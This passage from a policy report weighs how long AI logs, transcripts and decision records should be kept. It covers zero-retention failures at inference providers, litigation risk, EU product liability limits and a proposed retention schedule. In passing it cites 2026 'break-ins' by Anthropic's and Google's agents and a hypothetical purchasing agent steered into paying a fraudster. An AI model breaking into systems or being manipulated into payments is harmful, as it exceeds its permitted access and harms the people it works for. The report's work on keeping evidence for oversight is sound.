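These findings concern particular companies and routes, so they don't show how often zero data retention fails in general. Many of the problems arose because a prompt can pass through several companies. A customer may have a no-storage agreement with only the first. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes marketplaces that send each request to the cheapest seller. On one of them, some sellers had switched on logging to collect what passed through.

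OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the connections through which providers offer particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks, which should be more reliable than trusting a contract.

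When zero data retention fails, a stranger can end up with a copy of everything a customer typed, while the customer has no record with which to investigate a harm because she believed that none existed.

### How the costs grow with time

A longer retention period preserves more evidence only up to a point, but the amount a thief can steal keeps growing. Suppose a company handles one million chats a month and discovers a fault 18 months after it began:

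| Retention period | Share of affected chats that survive | Chats a thief could copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1 million |
| 6 months | 33% | 6 million |
| 18 months | 100% | 18 million |
| 5 years | 100% | 60 million |

Up to 18 months, evidence and exposure grow at the same rate. After that, keeping the records longer adds exposure but no more evidence about this fault. The company doesn't know the discovery delay in advance, though, and another fault might take four years to surface. It can reduce the risk by encrypting older chats and storing the key elsewhere, which makes the chats slower to search but much harder to steal.

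Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. Amazon's cheapest archive costs about US$1 per terabyte a month. A service with 100 million conversations a day, at ten kilobytes each, would produce one terabyte a day, and a year's conversations would cost about US$365 a month to store. Protecting and searching an archive costs far more, as US agencies found when they tried to keep 30 months of security logs. Agents' transcripts, images and video also take up much more space than chats.

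The fourth premise is therefore easiest to defend for decision records about loans, benefits and jobs, which are small and may help the people they describe. It is hardest to defend for everyone's private conversations, because keeping them would expose millions of people to the risk for the sake of a few investigations.

### Records as evidence against their owner

Besides protecting users' privacy, companies have a reason to delete records because, as McGregor warns, an opponent could use them in court. Parties to roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, so companies had a recent reminder that internal documents can cost them money in court.

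A similar problem arose at the Post Office in 2013, after it began holding weekly calls to collect reports of faults in Horizon. That August, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office, wrote that he had learned of an instruction to shred the minutes of the calls. He warned the Post Office that it had a duty to record and keep such information.

Good records can also protect a company, as they did when regulators investigated the Apple Card. But a company that can choose what to keep may keep far more records about the systems it trusts than about those it worries about. The surviving records would then make AI systems look safer than they are.

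One answer is to protect people who report problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except after accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. McGregor wants AI developers to adopt a similarly blameless approach. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a way to report them to the federal government.

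Companies could use the protection to hide evidence from victims. US law on patient safety suggests a way to prevent this. Since 2005 hospitals have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to specialist safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those analyses in a lawsuit. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still get it. A similar law for AI could protect a company's study of why its model failed but leave the log and the decision record available to the person harmed.

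McGregor also suggests having companies' own lawyers turn incident reports into instructions for engineers, in a way that doesn't add to the legal risk. This may encourage companies to learn from their mistakes, but courts don't always accept that a lawyer's involvement makes a document confidential. In 2020 a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on the theft of its customers' data, even though its lawyers had arranged the investigation.

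Courts can also penalize a party for failing to keep records by assuming that the records would have hurt its case, which is called an adverse inference. Under US federal rules on electronic records, a judge can tell a jury to assume this only if the party had a duty to save the records and destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. That duty normally begins once the party expects a lawsuit, so a company that deletes every log after 30 days, long before anyone complains, faces very little risk of this penalty.

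The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not to an unfair refusal of a loan. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal" and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company that has lawfully deleted its logs can argue that it has nothing to disclose.

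A legal minimum for keeping records makes an adverse inference fairer, because the organisation knows in advance what it must keep. Without one, companies might respond to the threat of an adverse inference by keeping everything for as long as anyone could sue, which would be open to the privacy objection. The Dutch benefits office had clearly broken such a minimum when it destroyed its appeal files, and that made it easier to justify a lower standard of proof for the parents.

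## What retention period each oversight task would need

A fair legal minimum for keeping records depends on what people will use them for. The four main tasks after an AI system harms someone are stopping the harm, explaining its cause, finding everyone affected and deciding their claims. These tasks need different records for different lengths of time, so a single period for all logs, such as the AI Act's six months, will be too long for some and too short for others.

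### Four tasks

An inspector usually needs only recent records to stop a harm. If a benefits tool uses the wrong formula, last week's decisions contain the error, and an inspector who recalculates a few of them has enough reason to switch the tool off. The main exception is a small gap between groups at a small organisation. The hypothetical lender with 200 applications a month needed 42 months of files to detect such a gap.

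Explaining what caused a harm requires records from when the cause arose. Ezell and colleagues match types of record to types of cause. For example, they match change logs to faults in an agent's training or design, and records of web pages, e-mails and tools to anything in the agent's surroundings that misled it.

Some of this evidence disappears almost at once. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that systems rarely save the exact text in a model's context when it acted. A longer retention period doesn't help if the software never stored that text.

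The evidence may also be spread over several organisations. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a financial firm's AI agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its prompts, its logs and the documents the agent consulted. Only the model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator with no access to either company's records can only observe how the agent behaves. If the developer deletes its records after a month, the firm will be unable to rule out a fault in the training, even if it keeps its own records for ten years.

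Finding everyone affected requires a short record of every decision since the fault began and a way to contact each person.

Deciding a claim requires the most detail about one person, such as what she entered and what she would have received without the fault. The organisation needs this information until she can no longer sue.

### Adding up the period

The period for deciding claims has three parts:

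required period = discovery delay + time to investigate + time for claims

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, uses similar reasoning for the logs of police and other law enforcement bodies. Its *How long can we keep logs for* says that the law sets no fixed retention period and that organisations should allow for longer investigations or criminal proceedings.

Discovery delays vary, so an organisation has to choose what share of harms it wants to cover. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of m, the delay that covers a share p of harms is

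−m × ln(1 − p)

For a continuing harm, the discovery delay is measured from when the first victim was harmed, so it already includes the time the fault was active. If the only available figure is measured from a later date, such as the day the organisation retired the faulty system, the organisation has to add how long the fault was active. To explain the cause, it also has to add any time between the cause and the first harm.

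The table works this out for an invented welfare scoring tool and for the invented purchasing agent that paid a fraudster.

| | Welfare tool | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average discovery delay (assumed) | 4 years | 3 months |
| Share of harms to cover (chosen) | 80% | 90% |
| Delay that covers this share | 6.4 years | 6.9 months |
| Time from cause to first harm (assumed) | None | 8 months |
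| Time to investigate (assumed) | 1 year | 2 months |
| Time for claims (assumed) | 2 years | 3 years |
| **Period for explaining the cause** | **7.4 years** | **About 17 months** |
| **Period for finding everyone affected** | **7.4 years** | **About 9 months** |
| **Period for deciding claims** | **9.4 years** | **About 3 years 9 months** |

The assumed averages are loosely based on the delays for MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefit model, OxRec, and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models. The eight months run from the fraudster's first e-mail to the payment.

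Under these assumptions, six months of logs would include the welfare tool's first victim in only 12% of cases. For the agent, they would include the harmful payment in 86% of cases, but never the first e-mail. Some default retention periods are much shorter. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds that OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, although it stores its more detailed session transcripts separately. Runtime logs kept for 24 hours would include the harmful payment in about 1% of cases. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* warns that the 30-day default for the company's logs is too short for most security investigations. Thirty days of logs would include the payment in about 28% of cases.

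The retention periods depend heavily on the share of harms they are meant to cover. Each time the share of missed harms is halved, the welfare tool's period grows by 2.8 years, so covering 90% of harms takes 12.2 years and covering 95% takes 15. If the average delay is eight years instead of four, covering even 80% takes almost 16 years.

A legal hold can allow a shorter ordinary retention period. If the welfare office stops all deletion on the day it discovers the fault, an ordinary period of 6.4 years is enough, because the hold then preserves the records for the investigation and the claims. The office could delete the records of systems with no known fault three years sooner. This works only if someone issues the hold promptly and it covers every store of records, and the Dutch benefits office met neither condition.

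### The EU's new limits on product claims

How long victims have to claim depends on the law they sue under. For injuries and property damage in the EU, that law will increasingly be *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Its new rules on defective software also cover AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.

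The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may not yet be able to use the new rules against a company.

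An injured person has three years to sue from when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. She also has to sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if she could not sue in time because the injury was slow to emerge.

Suppose a company sells an AI app that recommends doses of a medicine:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | The app goes on the market |
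| March 2030 | The app recommends far too high a dose to a patient |
| September 2030 | The six-month minimum for the log ends |
| June 2033 | Doctors find that her kidneys are damaged |
| February 2034 | She learns that the app was at fault |
| February 2037 | Her three years to sue end |
| January 2039 | The ten-year limit ends, as does the AI Act's period for technical documentation |
| January 2054 | The 25-year limit for slow injuries ends |

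If the company kept the log for only six months, it deleted the log almost three years before the diagnosis. The technical documentation lasts as long as the ordinary ten-year limit, but it would be gone for most of the extra time the directive allows for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification, including one made through an update or an AI system's continued learning, starts a new ten-year limit for the modified product.

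A court can order the company to disclose evidence only after the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate. According to the directive's introduction, the company may have to compile new documents from its existing records. The company can also ask the court for relevant evidence that the patient holds, so her screenshots and medical letters could matter to both sides.

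The directive sets no retention period, but missing records can still count against the company. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. An app that deletes its logs after six months still has that function, so this presumption probably wouldn't help the patient. A court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption, which will be harder without the log.

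Companies also need records to defend themselves. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. To use it in 2037, the company would probably need its test results from 2029.

The directive doesn't cover most of the harms in welfare and credit, because financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough for a claim. It also excludes data used for work, so a business couldn't claim for a customer database that an agent deleted, though a family might be able to claim for deleted photographs. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so a teenager with an eating disorder might sue over a recommender system. She would have to show a defect in the software, because the directive does not treat information, such as the posts, as a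 product.

### When another year costs more than it is worth

Legal limits show how long a record could be useful, but keeping it that long may not be worth the cost. A simple rule is to keep each record as long as having the evidence for another year is worth more than the cost of storing it.

Let V be the loss if the record is missing when someone needs it, multiplied by the chance that the record concerns a harm at all. Let c be the yearly cost of keeping the record, including the risk of a leak, and m the average discovery delay. If delays are exponential, the yearly chance that a harm surfaces when the record is t years old is (1 ÷ m) × e^(−t ÷ m). Another year of storage is therefore worth about V times that chance. Setting this equal to c and solving for t gives

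retention period = m × ln(V ÷ (c × m))

Suppose a hidden fault affects one decision in 1,000, and a victim loses €2,000 if her record is missing. Then V is €2. If keeping a record costs ten cents a year and the average delay is two years, the retention period is 2 × ln(10), or 4.6 years. At that point the chance of discovery has fallen to 5% a year, so keeping the record another year is worth the same ten cents it costs.

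Nobody knows these inputs well. If V were ten times larger, the period would double to 9.2 years, and if it were ten times smaller, the period would be zero. Companies may also delete records too early because they pay for storage, while the victims bear most of the loss from a missing record. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss saves money by deleting the record immediately.

The average delay has a less obvious effect:

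| Average discovery delay | Retention period |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 4.6 years |
| 5 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 years | 6.9 years |
| 15 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 years | 0 |

Longer delays justify keeping records for longer, but only up to a point. If harms take 20 years on average to surface, the chance of discovery in any one year is never more than 5%, so no year of storage is worth more than it costs. The known cases are too few to estimate the average delay reliably, so this comparison of value and cost can't yet give a reliable retention period.

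The formula also assumes that discovery is most likely at the start, but the small lender's gap was hard to detect until the lender had years of data. Comparing each year's value with its cost could lead that lender to delete its files just before they became useful. The lender would have to compare the total value of keeping the files for several years with the total cost.

The rule is more useful for comparing options. For example, organisations benefit from moving old records to cheaper storage because, if that cuts the yearly cost from ten cents to one, the retention period rises from 4.6 years to 9.2. Vought's logging rules for US agencies use two tiers of this kind, as did the 30-month rule they replaced. But cheaper storage does not remove the risk of a leak, which may be the larger part of the cost.

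### What researchers and companies propose

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that organisations may need to keep logs for a long time if an agent's effects are delayed or spread over many people. In one example, an agent continually recruits staff for a company, and any bias might become apparent only after years, or when someone compares many companies that use such agents. The logs may also have to outlast the agent, because its effects can appear after it stops running, or because its user may start another with the same memory. Investigators would then have to combine both agents' logs. The paper doesn't propose a specific retention period, and it warns that detailed logs of an agent can amount to surveillance of its user.

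Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. They suggest following existing practice, such as Anthropic's 30-day default and its longer period for violations of its rules. Developers could also keep logs for longer in risky settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases, even without an incident. They also suggest allowing zero data retention only under strict conditions, which could reduce misuse.

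An extendable period helps only if someone suspects a problem before the default period ends. A 30-day default would have expired before Anthropic or Google discovered any of their break-ins. The longer period for risky settings is therefore the more important part of the proposal, but Ezell and colleagues don't say how long it should be.

Few proposals include a specific retention period. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for organisations that run AI agents, sets three years for audit logs. It also recommends keeping old versions of an agent's rules for the agent's lifetime plus three years. Three years would cover nearly all harms by the invented purchasing agent, but only about 53% of those by the welfare tool. The template offers little support for the three-year period. It cites Article 12 of the AI Act as one basis, but that article sets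 no retention period.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain incidents and dangerous capabilities. A report would have to include the date of discovery, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the date of the first harmful act or set a retention period for logs. A developer could therefore report on time even if it had already deleted the records that would explain the incident.

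### A possible schedule

The schedule below combines the calculations with the legal limits and the privacy objections. The last column shows how well supported each period is.

| Record | Use | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Low-risk uses, such as drafting e-mails | 30 days | Judgement |
| Full logs | Decisions about benefits, credit, jobs or sentences | 1 year | AI Act for the first 6 months, judgement for the rest |
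| Decision records | Benefits and criminal justice | 10 years | Evidence of delays of up to about 7 years, judgement on the typical delay |
| Decision records | Credit and jobs | Until the last date to sue, plus 1 year | Limitation periods, judgement on the extra year |
| Full transcripts | Agents that can spend money, delete data or reach outside systems | 1 year | Evidence from a few related incidents |
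| Short records of important actions | The same agents | 4 years | Judgement, based on the assumed delays |
| Source of each memory entry | The same agents | As long as the entry exists, plus 1 year | Judgement, as few attacks are on record |
| Private chats | Consumer chatbots | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Judgement about privacy |
| What users saw | Large recommender systems | 3 years, for a random sample of users | Judgement |
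| Version history and tests | All of the above except low-risk uses | 10 years after last use, or 25 if the product could cause slow injuries | Evidence from OxRec, liability law for the 25 years |
| Working copy of each version | Decisions about people | As long as the decision records it produced | Evidence from Equifax, judgement on the period |

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a useful standard for short records of an agent's actions from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. Under this standard, each record should include the time, the details of the action, the outcome and the identity of whoever approved it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that keeping working copies of old versions would go beyond the AI Act's rules on documentation and logs.

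Ten years of decision records would have been enough for OxRec, but not for the earliest Dutch student grant checks. One year of transcripts would have covered all the agent break-ins discovered in 2026, but might not cover slower incidents that nobody has found yet.

The ten-year period is also the hardest to reconcile with privacy. An office in the EU would have to justify it under the GDPR and should at least use pseudonyms, although Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes still identify people.

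All these periods assume that the organisation stops deleting relevant records once it has a serious warning. The following events should trigger a legal hold:

| Event | What to preserve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit, official investigation or critical ombudsman's report | All records of the programme, including paper files and those held by suppliers | Evidence from the Dutch benefits office |
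| A warning from the organisation's own lawyers or staff | Decision records, advice and version history | Evidence from Robodebt and the Dutch benefits office |
| Several similar complaints or lost appeals | Decision records and complaint files | Evidence from the Dutch benefits office and Robodebt |
| A serious alert that staff can't explain | Agents' transcripts and the storage of affected servers | Evidence from OpenAI |
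| An incident at another organisation with a similar system or the same supplier | Transcripts from comparable uses | Evidence from Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face break-in |
| A plan to repair or replace a system with a suspected fault | A working copy of the old version and all its remaining records | Judgement |

Article 73 of the AI Act already contains a limited rule of this last kind. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a provider must investigate a serious incident after reporting it. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. The rule concerns changes to the system, so a provider might still argue that it could let old logs expire. The rule also applies only after the provider has reported an incident, which may be years after the first harm.

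A hold should specify which records it covers and when someone will review it, so that it affects fewer uninvolved people than the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations did. A benefits office that receives ten similar complaints could start by holding the records of the tool involved, and extend the hold to other systems only if it finds they share the faulty rule.
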